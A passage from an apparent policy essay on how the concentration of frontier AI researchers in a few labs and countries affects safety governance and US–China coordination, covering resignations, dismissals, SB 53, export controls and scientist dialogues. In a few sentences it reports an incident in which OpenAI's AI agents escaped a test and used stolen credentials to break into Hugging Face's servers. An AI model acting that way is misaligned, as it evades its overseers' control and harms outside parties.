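Kokotajlo's case comes closer to showing how much money a researcher would give up over a lab's culture. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company. He refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares after the threat became public, so he kept them. Still, he had been willing to lose them, and he was not moving to a rival that could offer him shares of its own.

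More people left later that year. Fortune (2024) described an exodus of researchers who worked on the safety of future, more general AI, and in October Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on policy, resigned too. His farewell essay criticised AI companies in general, blaming the gap between private and public interests and the difficulty companies have in checking one another's promises. No single lab could fix these problems by improving its culture. Fortune (2024) includes his departure in a string of high-profile exits with Sutskever's and Murati's, but executives leave for many reasons, and Murati later started a company that raised about $2 billion.

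Anthropic loses people over safety concerns too. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reports public resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI within a week. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 with an essay in The New York Times that compared the company's mistakes to Facebook's. As a lab grows and sells more, some who joined for its caution will presumably be disappointed, even if it remains more cautious than its rivals.

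Public resignations are hard to interpret because people who leave over a principle are much more likely to announce it than people who leave for a raise. They have also been too few to stop OpenAI's research and engineering staff from nearly doubling each year, so their main effect is on who remains. If the most worried people leave one lab and gather at another, the lab they left may become less cautious, which matters for safety governance.

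### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the leading labs took openly different positions on military work, which gave their employees an unusually clear choice. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", and when Anthropic refused, the government cancelled its contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks breaking down.

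Many employees of rival labs took Anthropic's side. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to adopt the same two limits. More than 30, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

The article names only one person who left over the deal, Caitlin Kalinowski. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She is not a clear example of a frontier researcher leaving, because OpenAI told The Decoder that she handled hardware and operations in its robotics division and was not a researcher. Others may have left quietly, but journalists would almost certainly have noticed if dozens of well-known researchers had resigned in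 protest.

The gap between 900 signatures and one known resignation resembles the gap between the number of scientists who considered leaving the United States in 2025 and the number who left. Resigning is harder than signing a letter because it means giving up shares, colleagues and a project. People who dislike a policy may also think they can do more about it from inside the company, and Google's history gives them some reason to think so. In 2018, staff protests helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

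Some employees may also have found OpenAI's deal acceptable. The company says its contract includes the limits Anthropic wanted, although The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) notes that the wording leaves room for interpretation. Others will have agreed with Altman, who said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. A researcher who wants to work on national defence has a reason to prefer OpenAI.

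Google later made a Pentagon deal too. Staff protested again, mainly through an open letter with about a thousand signatures, according to Fortune (2026). Organising had become harder since 2018 because the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its social network for staff. When most labs accept similar terms, a researcher who objects has fewer places to go, so a lack of departures is weaker evidence that staff don't mind the terms.

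The dispute could still have influenced moves without causing public resignations. For example, Anthropic may have received more applications from OpenAI and Google after February 2026. A simple test would compare how many people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before and after the deal with how many moved from OpenAI to Meta over the same months. Zeki appears to have the records for this test, but its published figures don't break the year into shorter periods.

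### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Labs also shape their culture through the people they dismiss. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

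OpenAI says it investigated the three safety researchers it fired and found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it has not published the details.

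The three dispute this, and each describes a different reason. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports their accounts:

- Korbak says that the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account the company had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it.
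- Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

In a joint letter, they also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest model to The Information and said they feared the company would use the dismissals to limit outside auditors' access.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule about confidential information while trying to inform an auditor, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't judge without the evidence, which OpenAI has not released. Employment law and privacy give it some reason to withhold the evidence, but a company with a weak case would also have reason to do so.

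A dismissal doesn't show where the dismissed person wanted to work, just as the expulsions of 1933 showed little about German scientists' preferences. As with the China Initiative, the dismissals would affect careers mainly by influencing colleagues who kept their jobs. Wang thinks these colleagues have learned that they could be fired for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. If many of them believe this, safety researchers would likely leave OpenAI at a higher rate than its other researchers over the next year, or fewer would accept its offers. The dismissals are too recent for either change to appear in career records.

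### Changing labs without changing cities

Nobody seems to have counted moves between frontier labs by metropolitan area, but the best-known ones were between employers based in the San Francisco Bay Area: from OpenAI to Anthropic and Meta, and from Thinking Machines to Meta and OpenAI. Even researchers who strongly dislike one lab's values therefore needn't leave the country to work at another. Li and colleagues can't test this because they kept only moves between companies with headquarters in the same region.

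Until recently, researchers who wanted to leave DeepMind had fewer alternatives in Europe. That is changing as foreign labs open offices there and former DeepMind employees start companies. DeepMind's share of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, with Anthropic and the French lab Mistral AI gaining the most. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program, left after nearly 13 years to found a company in London.

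China's labs are largely outside this market. Fortune (2026) notes that they are "not competing for the same talent pool" as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Some researchers in California may want to work at a Chinese lab because it releases its models openly, but they would have to change country, and often language. For most of them, a difference in publication policy is probably not enough reason to move.

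Lab culture can still lead people to change countries when the lab they want to join is in only one of them. A Canadian who most wants to work with Leike's team may move to San Francisco despite disliking American politics and the visa process. Migration statistics would count that person as someone the United States had attracted.

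## What concentration means for safety governance

Safety governance, meaning the laws, company rules and outside checks that try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, depends partly on where researchers choose to work. Their choices affect which governments can enforce safety rules, how hard staff can press their employers, and whether the most cautious researchers work at many labs or gather in one. For example, a Canadian who moves to San Francisco to join a lab comes under California's employment law and American export controls.

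### California's safety law

In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
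- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic spends on nine employees in a month. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly that lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

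No clause in the act limits it to developers based in California, and according to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the state will probably enforce it against companies that sell AI products there. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in two other states, New York and Illinois, where no leading lab has its head office. A large market evidently gives a government some power over labs based elsewhere.

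Location matters more for what a lab does internally before it sells anything. If a foreign lab uses a powerful model only for its own research, California has no sale to regulate and probably no power over the company. California can sue a lab headquartered in San Francisco whether or not it sells the model. The act's whistleblower protections are part of the state's labour code, so they presumably cover a researcher in San Francisco but not a colleague in the same lab's London office.

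Even where the state clearly has power over a lab, the law may not cover the event that matters. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The likely reason is that the act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

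### Threats to leave

The European Union regulates the labs mainly through access to its market. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its staff work, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the maximum is $15 million, 15 times California's maximum for one violation. But the act largely exempts research and testing before release, and a company can avoid the law by not selling in the EU. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the act, but within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

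California officials have heard similar warnings. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. His main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were, though Kwon's warning may also have influenced him.

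No frontier lab seems to have left California over SB 53, and no well-known researcher has publicly done so either. This is only weak evidence that labs would accept a tougher law, because SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents that the largest developers already published voluntarily.

A better reason to doubt such threats is that a lab moving from San Francisco to Austin would have to persuade its staff to move too. Texas put off many of the science students in Scheitle and colleagues' survey, and staff who stayed behind could join a rival the next week, because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. A lab can withdraw a product from Europe without asking anyone to move. A law that applies because of where labs' staff live may therefore be harder to escape than one that applies because of where their customers are, unless all the labs leave together.

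*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. This seems likely, since a lab that writes a safety framework for California has little reason to write a weaker one for use elsewhere.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The American government used its power over the labs much more forcefully in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

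Rozenshtein (2026) explains the probable legal basis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. American export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose such a restriction by letter, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

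Lawyers disagree about how well the rules fit. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the regulations a strained fit.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

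The order affected foreign researchers in an unusual way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that some of the people who created and maintain these models are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, it would also make foreign talent much harder to recruit.

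By his account, such a control would spare permanent residents. A French researcher with a green card could keep working, while an Indian colleague still in the much longer queue for one could not. The government would be sorting a safety team by country of birth, which has nothing to do with how trustworthy its members are.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended them, which also removed the licence requirement for deemed exports. No career records yet show whether the episode put off foreign researchers. Such a short ban may have had little effect on people already at the labs, but foreign researchers without green cards now know that the government can cut them off from their own work within an afternoon.

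The order also changed how other labs behave. Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly did not authorise licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result licensing in all but name. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that this administration sets the standards in secret and has a record of punishing its critics.

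The US government could act this fast because Anthropic and most of its staff are in the country. It had no comparable way to switch off a model developed in Hangzhou. Concentration therefore makes strict oversight possible, but it also makes the safety of many of the world's strongest models depend on one government's judgement.

### What scarce staff can demand

Researchers can also restrain labs from within. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and credited their successes to a shared culture and to the strong bargaining power that came from talent being scarce and in high demand. Concentration should help with both, because people who live near one another can organise more easily and a threat to quit is more credible when several rivals are hiring nearby.

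The best-known successful employee protest was against Google's Project Maven. About 4,000 employees, less than 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter, and about a dozen resigned. So a small minority can sometimes win, at least when it includes people the company can't easily replace.

Other campaigns have failed. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) describes an anonymous letter in which Google and Amazon workers asked their employers to cancel a contract with Israel. The companies kept the contract, and in 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against it. Frontier researchers' skills are probably rarer than those of many of the protesters, which would fit Belfield's explanation. If AI systems take over more of the labs' research, frontier researchers could lose some of their bargaining power.

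Staff do not always use their power on the side of caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board, whose duty was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days and most of the directors left. This is the strongest known case of staff leverage at a frontier lab, and staff used that leverage to defeat a board meant to restrain the company. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a high price, so it is hard to say how much they were protecting their own money rather than defending Altman.

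Employees on work visas have less freedom to use this leverage. When an H-1B job ends, the employee has up to 60 days to find another sponsor. A famous researcher in San Francisco could find one well within that time, but a junior researcher whose dismissal has made other labs wary might have to leave the country. Someone partway through a green card application may also have to redo much of the paperwork.

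Nobody seems to have measured whether visa holders at frontier labs speak out or resign less often. The closest evidence is the CSET survey, in which many foreign PhDs had immigration in mind when they chose their first job. People who choose an employer partly for its sponsorship probably also think about their visa before criticising that employer. The best test would follow the same people over time. If visas deter them from speaking out or leaving, more of them should sign open letters or change labs soon after getting a green card.

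SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The Assembly's analysis confirms that they removed contractors. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report that a company has broken the law.

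The act also protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or certain colleagues. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. A safety researcher fired for telling an evaluator too much, as Tomek Korbak says happened to him at OpenAI, might get no help from it.

The protection is fairly strong for those it does cover. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues. This matters most to visa holders, because an ordinary lawsuit would take far longer than their 60-day grace period.

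### When cautious researchers gather in one lab

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse, leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). The possibility of exit can make complaints more effective, because managers want to keep their staff. But if the people who care most leave first, few remain to complain.

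A hypothetical example shows how concentration could affect AI safety. Two labs each have 100 researchers, 30 of whom put safety first. Managers take an objection seriously only if more than 25 percent of researchers support it.

| Invented case | Safety-first at lab A | Safety-first at lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 7 safety-first researchers move from A to B | 23 of 93 (24.7%) | 37 of 107 (34.6%) |
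| 20 move from A to B | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 50 of 120 (42%) |
| Nobody moves, but A hires 100 people, 10 of them safety-first | 40 of 200 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

After 20 people move, safety-first researchers can object effectively only at lab B, although their total number across the labs has not changed. Seven departures are enough to make objections at lab A ineffective. Rapid hiring can have the same effect without any departures, and may be the more common danger because the leading labs are growing so fast.

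Whether sorting does harm depends on how much support an objection needs to be effective. If it needed 35 percent, neither lab could have mounted an effective objection at the start, but lab B could after the 20 moves. If 10 percent were enough, both labs could do so before and after the moves. Nobody knows the true figure, and the Maven protest suggests that an objection's success may depend more on who objects than on how many do.

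Whether concentration improves safety also depends on where the danger comes from. If one careless lab could cause a catastrophe, a careful rival helps little, and the 20 researchers would have done more good by staying at lab A. But they may have done more by leaving if lab A was ignoring them, or if lab B can build a leading model safely and show customers and legislators that this is possible. The founders of Anthropic made roughly this bet when they left OpenAI.

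Concentration makes this kind of sorting easier. If the labs were in different countries, more of the people unhappy with lab A would stay and argue, though some would stay and keep quiet.

### Whether governments can hire their own experts

Outside checks require people who understand frontier models and do not work for the labs. The best-known public employer of such people is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, less than Anthropic pays its staff in a week. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

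AISI has advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year, or about $190,000. Anthropic spends nearly seven times that per employee, though not all of it is pay. In the simple choice model with a weight of 1 on pay, a pay gap that large would leave AISI with 13 percent of researchers with offers from both, if the jobs were otherwise alike. That might be enough, because AISI needs a few hundred people at most and can also attract those who want to work for the public.

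AISI benefits from being in London, where DeepMind trains many researchers and long non-compete clauses make it harder for them to join a rival, but presumably not a public body. But the institute also opened an office in San Francisco, which suggests that London alone could not supply all the people and contacts it needed. The American government generally hires only citizens, which rules out many of the foreign researchers that American AI labs depend on.

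Even good evaluators can do little without access to the models. Anthropic's cooperation allowed AISI to help test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The June order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, so it presumably shut out AISI's testers too. The administration has since adopted a framework for new models but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, asks whether that framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could not test those models, however good the evaluators it hired.

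### Should one country attract the talent?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the United States make immigration easier for AI scientists through special visa routes, separate from any wider immigration reform. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper compares today's researchers to the immigrant scientists of the Manhattan Project. It also calls for companies to vet staff more thoroughly and for the government to share information about fired employees it considers serious security risks. Together, these proposals would make it easier for foreign researchers to enter the country but expose them to more suspicion at work.

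One objection is that attracting more talent speeds up a dangerous race. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that an American drive for AI dominance would carry a high risk of war and of humans losing control of AI. They want governments to build the means to halt frontier development everywhere. They do not discuss visas in making this case, but if they are right, visas that help American labs move faster make things worse. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves accept that competition between countries can lead developers to neglect safeguards.

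The best reply is that a researcher who can't enter the United States usually carries on working somewhere else. Suppose someone gets 20 percent more done in San Francisco than in Beijing because of better colleagues and more chips. Admitting them adds the equivalent of a fifth of a researcher to the world's total effort, but moves all of their work to a place with SB 53 and a fairly free press. METR and the institute where Barnett and Scher work are both in nearby Berkeley. Hendrycks and colleagues would add that they do not want an American monopoly. They expect rival states to deter one another's reckless projects by threatening sabotage.

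This reply is weaker if the researcher would otherwise have worked on something harmless. A Chinese graduate who can't get into Stanford may join DeepSeek, but one from a country without a frontier lab may end up in medical imaging or banking. Moving that person to San Francisco adds a researcher to the race. The reply also depends on American oversight being good, which critics of the June order have reason to doubt.

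The other main objection is that concentration leaves most countries without a say. Okolo and Raji argue that the countries losing talent fall further behind as the leading companies grow, and a government without its own experts will struggle even to judge what a lab tells it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) sums up the June order's message to the rest of the world as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

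Supporters of concentration can answer that a country does not need its own labs to regulate them. The EU regulates them through access to its market, and Britain, with about 100 specialists, has helped test leading American models. Supporters can add that spreading frontier research across 20 countries would create 20 places where something could go wrong, some with hardly any safety law. But only rich or populous countries can have this kind of influence over foreign labs. Chile has no frontier lab, and its market is too small to give it leverage. When the Commerce Department's letter took Fable 5 offline, Chileans lost access along with everyone else, and their government had no part in the decision.

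## What concentration means for international coordination

Neither the United States nor China can regulate the other's labs, so binding the leading labs in both countries to a safety rule would require the two governments to agree. The two countries' researchers are less divided than their governments. About two in five NeurIPS authors working in America earned their undergraduate degree in China, and some of China's best-known founders and professors trained in America. Sheehan and Zhuang call the two research communities "deeply intertwined". Scientists who move between the countries also tend to keep writing papers with people in the country they left.

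As more Chinese researchers spend their whole careers at home, there will be fewer ties between them and researchers abroad. How much this matters for an international agreement depends on what researchers use those ties for.

### What personal ties can carry

When researchers stop moving between countries, the sharing of tacit knowledge probably declines first. A researcher in Beijing can download an American paper on testing models for dangerous behaviour, but the paper may leave out the versions of the test that failed. Someone who worked on it could explain those failures in person, unless visa refusals or travel bans keep the two from meeting.

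Personal contact also helps people agree on terms. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve meetings of a dialogue on AI and security. Its most tangible product is a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). A glossary is useful, even though it doesn't settle any dispute, because two governments that mean different things by "autonomous" could sign the same text and later accuse each other of breaking it.

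Early news of accidents might be the most valuable thing researchers in different countries can share with each other. If a lab in Hangzhou found that its AI agents had copied themselves onto outside servers, an engineer there could warn a former classmate in San Francisco days before any official notice. But employment contracts and secrecy laws often forbid engineers to share the details that make a warning useful. There seems to be no published example of such a warning between American and Chinese labs, though a successful one might well stay private.

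Trust is hard to measure and can break down inside a single company. Metz and Tan report that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. Yao thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with those statements, but did not see a way to stay. Because Yao moved between two American labs, the move would not appear in counts of migration between the United States and China.

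### Joint papers

Co-authorship is the easiest of these ties to count. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* reports that Chinese and American researchers wrote 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. American and British researchers, the next most productive pair, wrote 3,560. A newer study by alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI research, also found more joint work between the United States and China since 2018 than between any other two countries. According to Metz and Tan, Microsoft, which has long had laboratories in China, co-wrote at least 92 important papers with Chinese organisations, and Meta co-wrote at least 28.

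A total since 2018 cannot show whether collaboration is now growing or shrinking. Other evidence suggests that it has stalled or declined:

- The number of joint papers grew by only 2.1 percent between 2020 and 2021, the smallest rise since 2010, according to Stanford figures quoted in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).
- The same paper finds that the international share of machine-learning papers fell between 2020 and 2024, and links this to fewer papers by Americans and Chinese together.
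- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications and describe the years from 2022 to 2025 as a period of "strategic bifurcation". In the same research, the partnership between the two countries peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that the United States and China collaborated less than expected between 2000 and 2021, and that the gap grew. No other pair of countries wrote more papers together, but both publish so much that even more would be expected. If China published five times as many AI papers as Britain, for example, Americans choosing foreign partners at random would write five times as many papers with Chinese colleagues as with British ones. In 2021 they actually wrote only 2.7 times as many.

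Growth in Chinese research, as well as politics, could explain the decline. A Chinese laboratory that writes 10 of its 50 papers with foreigners has an international share of 20 percent. If it grows and publishes 100 papers, still 10 of them with foreigners, the share halves although no one has cut any ties. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) finds that China's share of internationally co-authored papers fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022. The drop was 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology, whereas one would expect a larger drop in engineering if governments were protecting strategic technology. The paper therefore attributes much of the decline to China's growing research capacity. But the pandemic and the general fear that followed the China Initiative could also have affected every field, so politics may still have contributed.

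China has been American AI safety researchers' largest source of foreign co-authors since 2017, when it overtook Britain, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. Joint papers also reveal little about whether frontier developers in different countries talk to each other, because their labs keep much of their work secret.

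### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

NeurIPS is one of the main places where researchers from the two countries meet. The foundation that runs it is based in San Diego, so American sanctions law applies to it even when the conference takes place abroad, as in Sydney in December 2026.

On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS foundation published a handbook for authors that linked to a US government database of sanctioned organisations. As written, the rules barred dozens of Chinese entities, including Huawei and the AI company SenseTime. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that on 25 March the China Computer Federation urged Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for the conference. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology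 (CAST), an influential state-backed body, accused the conference of politicising science. On 27 March CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS withdrew the restriction soon afterwards.

NeurIPS (2026) said the database covered far more organisations than the law required it to exclude, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and apologised. The corrected rule, set out in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only "Specially Designated Nationals", the people and organisations under the strictest American sanctions. US law forbids providing them with services, which the foundation takes to include reviewing and publishing papers.

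The mistake lasted four days, but its effects have continued. CAST still refuses to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assesses scientists. A Chinese scientist who had helped run reviewing at the conference told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" at home and harm their careers. The dispute also affected at least one researcher who already lived in America. Jiang Nan, who works at the University of Illinois, declined to review for the first time since 2020.

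The dispute shows how easily a country can lose a meeting place even when it bars no one from entering. It may also distort the main measure of where researchers work. If one in five NeurIPS authors in China had stayed away in 2025, China's lead of 41 percent to 34 percent would have become an American lead of about 37 percent to 36 percent, even though no one had changed jobs. Any fall in China's share at NeurIPS 2026 will need checking against other conferences.

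### Dialogues between scientists

Smaller, unofficial meetings have held up better. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started them in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five sessions, near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

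Participants in Beijing agreed in March 2024 on five "red lines" that AI development should not cross, including building systems that replicate themselves without human approval or help develop weapons. The Shanghai session in 2025 dealt with AI deception, and the London declaration of 2026 concerns the loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. None of these statements binds a government or a lab, but they show that prominent scientists on both sides can describe the danger in the same words, which would save time in a formal negotiation.

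Many of the same people attended a separate meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee that includes Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Dawn Song of Berkeley.

Several of these people have studied or worked in both China and the United States. Yao taught at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before joining Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang and Xue earned doctorates in the United States, and Song moved there after a first degree at Tsinghua. This fits the idea that migration creates the ties that dialogue depends on. Most of DeepSeek's staff with known affiliations have never worked or studied abroad, so the next generation of senior Chinese researchers may know fewer people abroad. But scientists can also meet without having worked in the same country. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global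 Public Good* compares IDAIS to Pugwash, the Cold War scientists' conference that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Pugwash connected American and Soviet scientists even though almost none had worked in the other's country.

Some evidence suggests that the contacts influence policy in China. The Carnegie Endowment found that inviting leading Chinese scientists to international events, such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China. An internationally connected group there then created a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. The dialogues seem to have had less effect in the United States, where, according to the China Focus essay, the people who attend them and the security experts who advise Congress work in largely separate circles. Western participants also have reason to wonder whether a Chinese colleague is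 speaking independently, because the new Chinese network includes agencies with direct government ties.

It is unclear whether visas or travel limits have kept anyone away. None of the five IDAIS sessions took place in the United States, where visas are a problem for many Chinese scientists and where Chinese officials have reportedly advised AI leaders not to go, but the organisers may have preferred neutral places or had hosts elsewhere. *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (Park, 2026) reports that by May 2026 some prominent Chinese AI figures needed government approval for any trip abroad. Such rules are likely to affect engineers at frontier labs more than eminent professors, so a dialogue could keep its famous participants but lose the people who know most about current models. Comparing who was invited with who came could show whether this is happening, which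 lists of signatories can't.

In 2025 the Trump administration also blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped bring the two sides together as a partner in the Beijing dialogue. According to The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025), this was likely to make joint work on AI's risks harder.

### Why governments restrict the ties

Governments have a serious reason to restrict contact, because a conversation about how to contain a powerful model can also reveal how to build one. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. Metz and Tan mention a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023. A hacker doesn't need a visa or a job, so that case is a reason to improve computer security, not to hire fewer Chinese researchers.

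Sheehan told Metz and Tan that the benefits of Chinese talent far outweigh the risk of espionage. This assumes that the researchers would otherwise strengthen Chinese labs and that companies can guard their most valuable secrets. Someone who wants tighter restrictions must assume that the secrets at risk are worth more than the work lost, and that the restrictions would stop the people who would steal them. Nobody has good figures for either the benefits or the risk.

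The subject of the contact also matters. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that rivals could work together on ways to verify agreements and on shared safety protocols, because these reveal relatively little about how to make models stronger. For example, two teams could develop a tamper-proof seal for a data centre without discussing what runs inside it.

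### Whether a lead helps

Another argument for restricting ties is that the world would be safer if one country had a clear lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses this using a model of competing AI developers. Each developer decides how careful to be, and care slows it down. A developer receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures hostility.

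Let s be the chance that the leader's system causes no disaster, and Δ the size of its lead, measured so that full precautions cost 1. The follower can overtake by being less careful by Δ, and prefers to do so if

s − Δ > (1 − e)·s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

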